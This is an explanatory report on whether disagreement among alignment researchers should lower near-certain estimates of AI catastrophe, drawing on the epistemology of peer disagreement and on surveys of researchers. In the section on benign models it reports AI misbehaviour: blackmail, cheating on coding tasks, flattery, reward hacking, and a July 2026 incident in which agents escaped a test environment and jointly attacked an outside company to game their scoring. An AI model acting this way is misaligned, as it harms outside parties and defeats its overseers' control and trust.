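# Whether disagreement among alignment researchers should lower near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe

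## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who are about equally well placed to answer a question. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, have argued since the early 2000s over what such people should do when they learn that their answers differ. Alignment researchers, who work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, face the same problem when they estimate the probability of doom, meaning that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Some of them put it above 95%, while others who know the same arguments put it far lower. In this report, a near-certain estimate is one of about 95% or more.

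The question is whether disagreement among colleagues is in itself a reason for a researcher who is nearly certain of AI catastrophe to lower her estimate, and whether that reason is strong enough to take her out of near-certainty. For example, a researcher who has spent years on the arguments might put the probability at 99%, then learn that several colleagues who have read the same papers, and whose work she respects, put it between 10% and 50%. Either she or all of them may have missed something decisive.

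### Credence, odds and the last one per cent

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) uses "disagreement" for any difference between two people's credences, though it describes this use as slightly artificial. This report uses the word the same way, so that it covers a researcher who is nearly certain of AI catastrophe and a colleague who gives it a 50% chance but doesn't deny that it will happen.

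Odds show differences between near-certain probabilities more clearly than percentages do. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 99% is odds of 99 to 1.

| Credence in doom | Odds | Credence that doom does not happen | Odds divided by, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1% | – |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 5% | 5.2 |
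| 90% | 9 to 1 | 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 99 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 90% | 891 |

A researcher who lowers an estimate of catastrophe from 99% to 90% divides the odds by eleven and now considers a good outcome ten times as likely as before. The same nine-point drop from 59% to 50% divides the odds by less than one and a half.

Near-certainty is the hard case because a 99% estimate leaves one percentage point for every way of being wrong, including a false premise, a technical fix nobody has thought of yet, a political halt to development, and a slip in the researcher's own reasoning. If the argument for catastrophe requires five independent steps to hold, a researcher must be about 99.8% sure of each to reach 99% overall. At 98% per step, she reaches only about 90%. Several independent routes to catastrophe would make a high estimate easier to reach. Even weak evidence of error can matter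 a lot to a 99% estimate, because it leaves almost no room for error, while a 60% estimate already leaves plenty.

Some high figures are conditional estimates, meaning the probability of doom if some event happens, such as somebody building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) with present methods. A researcher with a conditional estimate of 99% who sees a 30% chance that nobody builds such a system may have an overall estimate nearer 70%. A researcher may give a low figure because they have a benign model, meaning a worked-out view of how AI development will go in which doom is unlikely or avoidable, or only because they doubt a step in the pessimist's argument, without having an alternative.

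### Peers, and two kinds of credence

An epistemic peer is, roughly, an equal on the question at hand. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007), you count a friend as a peer about a horse race if, before the race, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. One peer may know more background and the other may have spent longer on the problem, as long as these differences roughly cancel out.

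The word "peer" can mean two things, and people with extreme credences are the most likely to confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "likelihood peer", who is as likely as you to judge the question correctly, from a "conditional peer", who is as likely as you to be right supposing that the two of you disagree. In its example, someone very confident of global warming thinks Taylor is just as good a judge of the matter, and therefore expects Taylor to agree. If Taylor turned out to deny global warming, he would be over 95% sure that Taylor was wrong, so Taylor is his likelihood peer but not his conditional peer. Our researcher could likewise sincerely consider her colleagues as good as she is at judging AI risk, and still think they are almost certainly wrong if they disagree with her about doom. In what follows, a peer is someone you judge, before considering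 the present dispute, as likely as you to get the question right. This definition leaves open whether she may judge a colleague less reliable once she considers the dispute.

She also has two credences to keep apart. Her independent impression is the credence her own reading of the arguments supports, before she allows for what others think. Her all-things-considered credence is the one she holds after allowing for what they think and why. The terms come from blogs, not from academic philosophy. The EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, traces the idea to a reader's comment on the blog Overcoming Bias and notes that Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". An independent impression can take in a colleague's reasons, if she knows them and thinks they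 have force, but it leaves out the mere fact that he holds his view.

Philosophers have drawn much the same distinction. *Six Roles for Inclination* introduces it with an example about a logic team. Ash works through a problem and gets the answer p, then sees that her teammate Violet, who has a better record, got not-p. Ash should now think not-p is the likelier answer. Since a logic problem supports whatever its correct answer is, she should even think that the problem itself probably supports not-p. Yet she still gets p each time she goes through the steps. That p is her inclination, the philosophers' counterpart of an independent impression, and it can persist even after she has completely changed her mind about who is right.

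Ash has a practical reason to keep it. Suppose Violet is right 90% of the time, each of the other four players is right 75% of the time, and they all err independently. If each player votes for her own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If they all copy Violet, the team is right 90% of the time.

The researcher could therefore lower her all-things-considered estimate to 80% and still truthfully say that the arguments seem to her to support 99%. The question is whether disagreement should lower her all-things-considered estimate.

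### Two friends and a restaurant bill

Much of the philosophical debate centers on an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people at dinner can all see the bill's total, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Christensen and his friend each work out the shares in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have done this at dinners together for years. They usually agree, and when they don't, she has been right as often as he has. Neither is tired tonight or has had noticeably more wine than the other, and both felt as sure of their sums as usual.

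Christensen concludes that he should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45. He also thinks, a little more tentatively, that he should give the two answers roughly equal credence. This gives him no reason to believe the answer is $44, because the compromise is between the friends' credences in each answer, and neither friend has grounds for a figure in the middle.

Conciliationism generalises this verdict. It holds that anyone who learns that a peer disagrees must move their credence towards the peer's. The strongest version, the equal weight view, gives a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. If one peer is at 70% and the other at 30%, and they have nobody else's opinion to go on, both should move to 50%. Averaging in the same way for the researcher at 99% and a single peer at 50% gives 74.5%, though averaging is only one way of combining two credences. Defenders of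 the equal weight view add an independence principle, under which one must judge a dissenter's reliability without using the reasoning under dispute. Christensen may therefore discount his friend's answer because she has been drinking, but not on the grounds that the right answer is $43. Milder conciliationists would still have him move towards her answer, but would let him give his own sum some extra weight.

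The steadfast view is that a person may sometimes keep their credence unchanged after learning that a peer disagrees. A steadfast philosopher can still accept that many disagreements should change people's minds. On one version, whether a person may keep their credence depends on whether they read the evidence correctly. If the share really is $43 and Christensen did the sum properly, he may keep his credence, and his friend has to revise. Other steadfast philosophers appeal to insights that a person cannot pass on to others, or to the trust that everyone has to place in their own faculties.

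Not all scientists behave like conciliationists. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists, students and alumni. One item asked whether finding that equally well-informed experts hold very different opinions sometimes makes the respondent less confident. Climate scientists averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint of 4, and of the five groups only the astrophysicists leaned towards moving closer to their peers. These self-reports can't settle what scientists ought to do. The researchers guess that the groups differ because climate scientists keep meeting ideological pundits who pose as experts, while astrophysicists who study cosmic rays work with patchy data and expect reasonable people to differ.

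Both camps often discuss the problem in terms of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, rather than first-order evidence, which is about the question itself. Higher-order evidence can arise without disagreement. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that, earlier that day, someone gave her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. The news isn't evidence about pharmacology, but she should still get someone to check the dose, even if she is in fact among the unaffected 1%. For an alignment researcher, a new result about how AI systems behave in training is first-order evidence about catastrophe, while the fact that a capable colleague read the same result and stayed at 10% is higher-order evidence. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, and the handbook chapter *Disagreement and Higher-Order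 Evidence* (2024) aims to clarify what the term means and how disagreement relates to it.

### Three questions

"Should disagreement lower a near-certain estimate?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in a 2005 paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that disagreement is not evidence about the disputed claim. He held that a competent peer's belief is evidence that the arguments support that belief, and that also counting it as evidence for the claim would count the same arguments twice. If Kelly was right, the researcher who hears "10%" learns something about her colleagues but gains no evidence about the likelihood of doom.

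Disagreement can count as evidence and still justify only a tiny change in confidence. In a variant of the dinner case, Christensen's friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the entire bill. Christensen thinks he need hardly change his mind. His confidence that $450 is wrong rests on a common-sense check, that a share can't exceed the total, and this kind of check fails far less often than mental arithmetic. He has no reason to think that his friend ran it. In *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, Worsnip defends a continuum of cases, from those that call for radical revision to those that call for virtually none, and the two dinners sit near opposite ends. Elga distinguishes deciding how good an adviser somebody is from deciding how far to change your view given that rating. Two people can agree about the second and still reach very different conclusions because they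 rate the adviser differently.

Whether the weight given to disagreement can bring a near-certain estimate below 95% depends on the starting point as well as the evidence. To get from 96% to 95%, the odds have to fall by about a fifth. From 99% they have to fall by a factor of 5.2, and from 99.9% by a factor of nearly 53. The same dissent, given the same weight, could therefore move one pessimist below 95% and leave another, who started higher, above it.

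High confidence does not by itself justify holding firm when someone disagrees. Christensen shows this with a lottery of a million tickets, each printed with three six-digit numbers whose sum is the number entered in the draw. He adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket, sees that the total doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper, and is more than 99.9999% sure that she has lost. She adds them up and says she has won. If he can rule out that she is joking, he should become much less confident.

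The example supports conciliation more than it seems to, though. Her announcement is strong evidence because an addition error would almost never produce the winning number. If each friend gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum matches the winning number one time in a million, the chance that she holds the winning ticket is about even after both have spoken. A colleague who puts the chance of doom at 10% is different, because a mistaken researcher could easily arrive at that figure. How far his estimate should lower a 99% estimate depends on how much more likely people like him are to arrive at 10% if doom is not coming than if it is.

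## Stating what is disputed and how far researchers differ

Two people can give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe without disagreeing, because they may mean different events. Public estimates differ in their outcome, end date and assumed conditions, and people often don't state all three. A pessimist has to work out which of her colleagues' lower estimates describe the same event as hers before she can judge whether they count against it.

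### Outcome, date and condition

Doom includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, but many publicly stated estimates cover only extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times covered his post in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported by Chivers in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Irreversible loss of control is disempowerment, even if nobody dies. Since extinction is only one form of doom, a consistent person's estimate for extinction can't exceed their estimate for doom, and it may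 be far lower.

Some questions concern an outcome that only partly overlaps with doom. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute put to experts and experienced forecasters in late spring 2026, about AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That includes extinction, which is also doom. But it also includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors in charge, which isn't doom, and it excludes a permanent AI takeover in which nobody dies, which is. The institute's figures therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on anyone's estimate of doom.

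The period an estimate covers matters because risk accumulates over time. If humanity had a 10% chance of going extinct in each of the next ten decades, given that it had survived until then, the chance over the century would be about 65%. A researcher who gives 10% for this decade and another who gives 65% for the century might therefore hold the same view.

Conditions can open the widest gaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its thesis concerns what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Write S for "somebody builds superintelligence with present methods". The overall estimate is then

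P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom given S) + P(not S) × P(doom given not S).

Suppose a researcher's conditional estimate is 99.5% and she thinks AI is harmless without S. Her overall estimate reaches 95% only if she is at least 95.5% sure that S will happen. If she is less sure, her overall estimate falls below 95%, even if she still thinks superintelligence would be just as dangerous. An overall estimate above 95% therefore normally requires near-certainty about both a technical question and a political one, and a colleague may dispute either.

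One person can consistently hold both Hubinger's "greater than 10%" and a pessimist's 99%. Suppose the pessimist means that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but she sees only a 15% chance that anybody will build it in the next ten years. Her estimate of extinction within the decade is then about 15%, so she can agree with Hubinger's statement. His figure doesn't show what he expects if somebody does build superintelligence with present methods, and that is where the two might disagree.

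People can also give the same probability of doom while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One person may say 10% because she thinks superintelligence is unlikely but would be deadly, while another says 10% because he thinks it is coming but will probably turn out fine.

### The near-certain estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A 2025 Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5% and that Soares told its writer his were "above 95 percent". Soares also objected to the word "risk", on the grounds that someone in a car heading for a cliff does not talk about "gravity risk". The article gives both numbers, without a date, straight after the book's claim that superintelligence would kill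 everyone. They are most naturally read as conditional on superintelligence being built, although the wording does not rule out overall estimates.

Even these two allies may differ substantially. A probability of 99.5% is odds of 199 to 1, while 95%, the lowest figure consistent with Soares's words, is odds of 19 to 1. Yudkowsky began his career wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and he still thinks people could align one in principle. He despairs because he thinks the necessary engineering is so far off.

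Their case starts from the claim that companies grow AI systems more than they build them. Companies train a model on text until it predicts well, and nobody understands the mass of numbers that results. The authors infer that whatever motives form inside such a system will be practically impossible to predict and will almost certainly not match human ones. If the system became more powerful than humanity, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those motives. Engineers could not learn from failure, because methods tested on weak systems would have to work the first time on a system able to defeat humanity.

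Other researchers who take the danger seriously have given much lower estimates. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. The interviewees are not a random sample. Palisade recruited through its own contacts, safety teams were overrepresented, and people with something to say were most likely to agree to an interview. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

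| Who | Figure | Outcome | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | Everyone dies | None stated | Probably that somebody builds superintelligence |
| Soares | Above 95% | Everyone dies | None stated | Probably that somebody builds superintelligence |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
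| Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction | Next decade | None stated |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None stated |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. Irving's estimate comes closest to plainly contradicting Yudkowsky's, but only if Irving thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive. If he gave it a 50% chance of arriving and was sure it would be fatal, he would also say about 50%. "Above 10%" and "at least 10%" are lower bounds, so they don't strictly exclude 99%, although few people who believed 99% would put it that way.

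Estimates varied widely as early as March 2023, when the blogger Scott Alexander collected them from people already concerned about AI, in a post that the SSC Podcast (2023) read out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, Christiano at 10–20%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35% and Yudkowsky apparently above 90%. Alexander put the average person working on alignment at about 30%. He warned that the list made Yudkowsky look more isolated than he was, because Alexander had trouble thinking of other pessimists who were famous enough and had published a number.

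### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys put the same questions to everyone, not only to well-known researchers. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger sent two questions in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres (the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI) and the funder Open Philanthropy, and a few had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. Forty-four people answered. The median answer to the first question was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For the second question, the median was 30% and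 the mean was about 40%.

Those figures come from people who knew the arguments, but the outcome they were estimating is broader than doom. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present would still qualify if it could have been drastically better than that. Respondents' comments also show how much their answers depended on how they interpreted the questions. One person who answered 50% to the second question said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have answered 38% on a literal reading. Even the most pessimistic commenter, who answered 98% and 96%, would have lowered the second answer to 85% if careless deployers didn't count as having intended anything else. Since one person's answer can fall by 35 points depending on the interpretation, a gap of that size between two people is weak evidence that they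 disagree about AI.

Some gaps in the survey are too wide for that explanation. One respondent answered two questions with 98% and 96%, while another answered the same questions with 1.9% and 2%. On the first question, their odds differ by a factor of about 2,500. The second respondent said the low figures did not come from doubt about AI progress, and put the chance of humans achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) at about 94%. Dividing 2% by 94% gives about 2.1%, so making the estimate conditional on that achievement barely changes it.

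In 2017 Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and himself put a high probability on AI risk, guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to his first survey question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical or strategy researchers from those organisations did so (58%), including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017 and partly to his own overconfidence. He also warned that people's views may have influenced whether they replied, so the 44 answers can't be taken as the opinion of the field.

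The best-known surveys of AI researchers in general come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In one version of the main question, respondents give the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is almost exactly doom as defined here. This version has no end date and doesn't assume that anybody builds superintelligence. In 2023 the 1,321 people who got it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that used the same question with an audience at Harvard. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who helped run the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction,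 depending on how the question was asked.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Fifty-one per cent of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

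The median doubled in a year, which overstates how much the answers changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, and only 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher. If that share had been two percentage points lower, the median of the combined answers would have been back below 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The survey sampled people who publish machine learning papers. Many of them may never have studied the case for doom, so a near-certain researcher could say that most have not yet formed a considered view. The researchers who ran it also think it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues it drew on. The answers also predate developments in 2025 and 2026. Still, the low estimates do not simply reflect indifference. Seventy-two per cent of respondents wanted more AI safety research, and 46%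 said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, though 83% said the same about AI helping to spread false information. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put doom at 10% and still worry more about something else.

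The Harvard audience shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Before the event, its members gave a mean of 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' figure on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, came from a different population, answered more than two years later, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and saw a version of the question with an extra parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". That word adds a condition, so a person who expects governments to impede AI development can give a high answer to the Harvard question and a much lower one to the original.

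Surveys record how far people differ but seldom why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) questioned 111 AI experts to learn why they disagree.

### Benign models

A low probability estimate gives a pessimist little to examine without the reasoning behind it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023) argues that debates between people who think the risk is extremely high and people who think it is medium-sized matter mostly because they point to different background models, which both sides should make explicit. Some optimists have described their models.

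The fullest direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They founded the AI company Mechanize and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Their essay rejects two of the book's premises.

One disputed claim is that training by present methods produces alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this by analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think this is far more like how a human brain learns than like evolution. They say "You do get what you train for," just as a child raised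 in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it.

They also dispute the evidence. In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems behaving badly, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users to excess. Barnett and colleagues point out that people also blackmail, cheat, hate and flatter. They think every case fits human-like motives better than alien ones, and that such behaviour is rare among the millions of conversations people have with these systems daily. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that friendly conversation proves little, because companies trained the models to talk that way. The essay compares this argument to suspecting a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office of planning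 to poison everyone. The friendly behaviour is consistent with a plot, but nobody has any specific reason to believe in one.

They reject the other premise too, that humanity gets only one try. They expect a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over the world. They suggest that Microsoft is in that position today, because nobody could simply switch it off, but it could not conquer anyone. During that period, developers would find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett and colleagues do expect some trouble, and name flattery and reward hacking (a system getting a high score in a way its designers didn't want) as plausible risks because existing systems show them.

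Even if Barnett and colleagues' first argument is right, it is not enough to justify a low estimate. One commenter on the essay objected that human preferences already conflict, and that a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could be a disaster. Barnett and colleagues claim only that superintelligent AI would be acceptable if superintelligent people would be and if the AI were morally similar to people. Their case for a low estimate therefore depends largely on their second argument, that there will be time to correct mistakes.

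An incident in July 2026, eight months after the essay came out, could make both near-certain researchers and the essay's defenders more confident. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to game it. This was reward hacking, the sort of failure the essay predicted, and people detected it and could respond. But the agents also escaped containment and acted together against an outside company, so anyone who expects the intermediate period to be safe for learning must assume that later failures will be as recoverable as this one.

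A second benign model is that AI is a normal technology. On this view, the Vox article says, AI will be "a big deal", as electricity and the internet were, and society will adapt to it as it did to them. The "normalists" who hold this view reject the idea that AI is so unlike every earlier technology that the usual mixture of research, regulation and adjustment cannot keep up. But the article attaches a condition to the view: nothing truly catastrophic will happen as long as people research how to make AI safe and regulate it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody stops the companies, while the normalists assume that society does its part, so some of the apparent gap is over how people will behave. The rest is a real disagreement over whether safety research and regulation would be enough. The article's writer, who trained in philosophy, found it hard to hold both accounts in mind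 at once and compared them to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

One respondent to Bensinger's survey, who gave estimates of 25% and 30%, described a milder view in which catastrophe is avoidable. Bensinger had asked people to imagine a civilisation that put a huge effort into safety research before anyone built advanced AI. The respondent reasoned that such a civilisation would have to be willing to give up a great deal of competitiveness, and that the resulting slack would probably remove the vast majority of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want all work on superintelligence to stop, could accept most of that reasoning but would dispute how likely the world is to behave that way.

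Many dissenters from near-certain estimates of catastrophe have no model of how things go well. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts that some AI systems can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at changing themselves, but he denies that such results by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Doubting that step lowers the estimate of catastrophe even without such a model.

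Hubinger accepts much of what the pessimists say, so they cannot explain his lower figure simply by saying he has missed the problem. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he wrote that researchers still lack a plan for aligning superintelligence and that it is unclear whether they are on course to find one. He also said that the risk from today's models is low and that his 10% figure was a personal view, not Anthropic's. To get from his premises to near-certainty, a pessimist has to add that nobody will find a plan in time and that a superintelligence built without one would almost certainly kill everyone. A person can accept that there is no plan today and still be unsure about both of these claims.

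### How many reject near-certainty

The published figures from the latest AI Impacts survey don't include the share of researchers who put the risk at 95% or above, but they imply that it was at most about 13%. The mean answer was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. The quarter of the sample who answered from 10% up to 25% contributed at least 2.5 points to the mean, and the top 26% contributed at least 6.5, which leaves at most 9.2 points. An answer of 95% is 70 points above the 25% already counted for each person in the top group, so at most 9.2/70, or about 13%, of respondents can have answered that high. The true share is probably much smaller, because this calculation puts 49% of the sample at exactly zero.

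Bensinger's respondents are more like the colleagues whom a researcher nearly certain of catastrophe would respect. At least half answered his second question with 30% or less. He published 19 of the answers with the respondents' comments, and only one of these was above 95%. The other 25 answers probably include few above 95%, if any, because he noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to comment.

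Many of these dissenters still think the danger is serious. Of the 18 commenters in Bensinger's survey who were below 95%, 14 gave at least 25% to one or both of his questions, though the questions covered a broader outcome than doom. In the larger AI Impacts sample, between 44% and 51% of the researchers who were not nearly certain still put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. These researchers agree with the pessimist that the risk is large but disagree that catastrophe is almost certain.

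## The case for moving towards one's peers

A pessimist who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99% has many colleagues who share her worries but give much lower estimates. Conciliationists think this disagreement gives her a reason to lower her estimate even before she learns why her colleagues disagree. They have defended that claim with several arguments, some of which support a much larger reduction than others.

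### Dissent as a sign of error

People misjudge evidence even when they weigh it carefully. Going over the arguments again often doesn't help, because someone who missed a flaw once is likely to miss it again. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen, 2013) bases its case on this fallibility. If other people assess the same evidence and reach a different answer, that is some reason to suspect that you have made a mistake, and often therefore a reason to be less confident in your conclusion.

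The argument applies even to someone who has made no mistake, like the doctor who was drugged but unaffected. In another version of that case, the doctor learns that many sober clinicians reached a conflicting diagnosis from the same symptoms and tests. Christensen thinks it would be highly irrational for her to stay as confident as before, even if her own diagnosis is correct. He argues that she can't dismiss the other clinicians on the grounds that the symptoms support her diagnosis, because whether they do is the question in dispute.

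Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% if she has read the arguments correctly, and at 30% if she has made an important mistake. Her overall estimate stays at 95% or above only if the chance of such a mistake is below about 6%. If her colleagues' dissent persuades her that the chance is 10%, her estimate falls to about 92%, even if she doesn't believe they have refuted her.

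Christensen thinks disagreement among competent people often calls for a large loss of confidence. His argument from error doesn't establish this by itself, because it supports lowering confidence but doesn't show by how much.

### A run of disputes

Elga argues for the equal weight view by asking what would happen if you gave your own verdict any more weight than a peer's. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider a peer, judge a series of races between two horses. Each time you disagree about the winner, you are 70% confident that you are right.

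If the disagreements are independent, then after twenty of them you should be about 95% sure that you have been right more often than your friend. After a hundred, you should be more than 99.99% sure. You would have concluded that you were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga calls this absurd, and thinks it would be just as absurd if you really were the better judge, because comparing two lists of verdicts doesn't show which list is more accurate. He compares it to testing your colour vision by looking at a wall, seeing red, concluding that the wall is red, and counting that as a success.

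Alignment researchers could easily mistake a colleague's disagreement for evidence of his bad judgment, because many of their disputes go unsettled for years. A pessimist might disagree with a colleague about whether training gives AI systems hidden goals, whether developers will get a second chance, and whether anyone will learn to read a system's motives in time. If she counts each dispute as his error, she will soon have a long record of his bad judgment that rests only on her own opinions. If she stays at 99% after he says 10%, she will add another near-certain error to that record. Elga's argument rules out using the record to show that she is the better judge, but it doesn't rule out using forecasts that both of them made and that events have since settled.

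Elga's full rule takes account of the circumstances of a dispute. When you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the issue through, that you would be right in a disagreement of that kind. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you may favour your own answer on a hot day. You may also favour it if her answer strikes you as insane, provided you would have expected in advance that such answers are usually wrong. This second exception may not help a pessimist who finds an estimate of 10% absurd, because the advantage can disappear if the other person finds the pessimist's answer just as insane, and optimists such as Barnett and his colleagues do find parts of the case for doom bizarre.

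The argument has two limits. The two friends back opposite horses, but a colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% isn't claiming the opposite of a pessimist who puts it at 99%. To apply Elga's rule, the pessimist has to ask which of them weighed the evidence better, and thinking that they are equally likely to have done so doesn't settle what her new estimate should be. The argument also applies only to people who sincerely regard the colleague as a peer. If she would have said in advance that she'd be right in 70% of their disagreements, it is consistent for her to be 70% confident that she is right in this one, but she needs some reason for that confidence other than the disagreements themselves.

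### Adam, Beatrice and an outsider

Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a dispute from an outsider's perspective. Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share everything they think bears on the question, Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows their credences and that they are peers. Since he has no reason to favour either of them, he should settle on 0.6. Over ten thousand such disputes, he would do better by splitting the difference each time than by leaning towards one of them.

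Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Adam finds the shapes of the leaves persuasive and Beatrice doesn't, and neither can understand why the other disagrees. If they really are peers, he is as likely as she is to be missing something.

Lewis argues that Adam shouldn't go above 0.6 on the grounds that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't, because that would count the leaves twice. Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything he made of the leaves, and it has already gone into the 0.6. If he moves up to 0.7 because of the leaves, and Beatrice moves down to 0.5 because of her doubts, Oliver can profit by betting against both of them.

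A pessimist who averages her 99% with a single peer's 50% gets 74.5%. She already counted the arguments for doom when she arrived at 99%, so their strength is no reason to move back up, though she will want to. Lewis holds that one's own conviction should weigh no more than any one peer's, so her estimate affects the average less as more peers are included. With nine peers at 30%, the average of all ten estimates is about 37%.

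Lewis defends moving towards one's peers by comparing people to unreliable thermometers. If the thermometers' errors are independent, the average of ten readings has about a third of the error of a single reading, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. But alignment researchers' errors are not independent, since they read the same papers and talk to each other. If ten researchers all trust the same mistaken argument, averaging their estimates does little to reduce the error it causes.

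Symmetry also establishes less than Lewis's example suggests. Two peers with the same information should end up with the same credence, but that credence need not lie between the two they started with. In a footnote, Lewis gives an example from Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. One learns that the first coin landed heads, the other learns that the second did, and each reports a probability of one half. Once they hear each other's reports, both should be certain, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have reported zero. This can't happen to Adam and Beatrice, who have pooled all their reasons, but it could happen to researchers who haven't.

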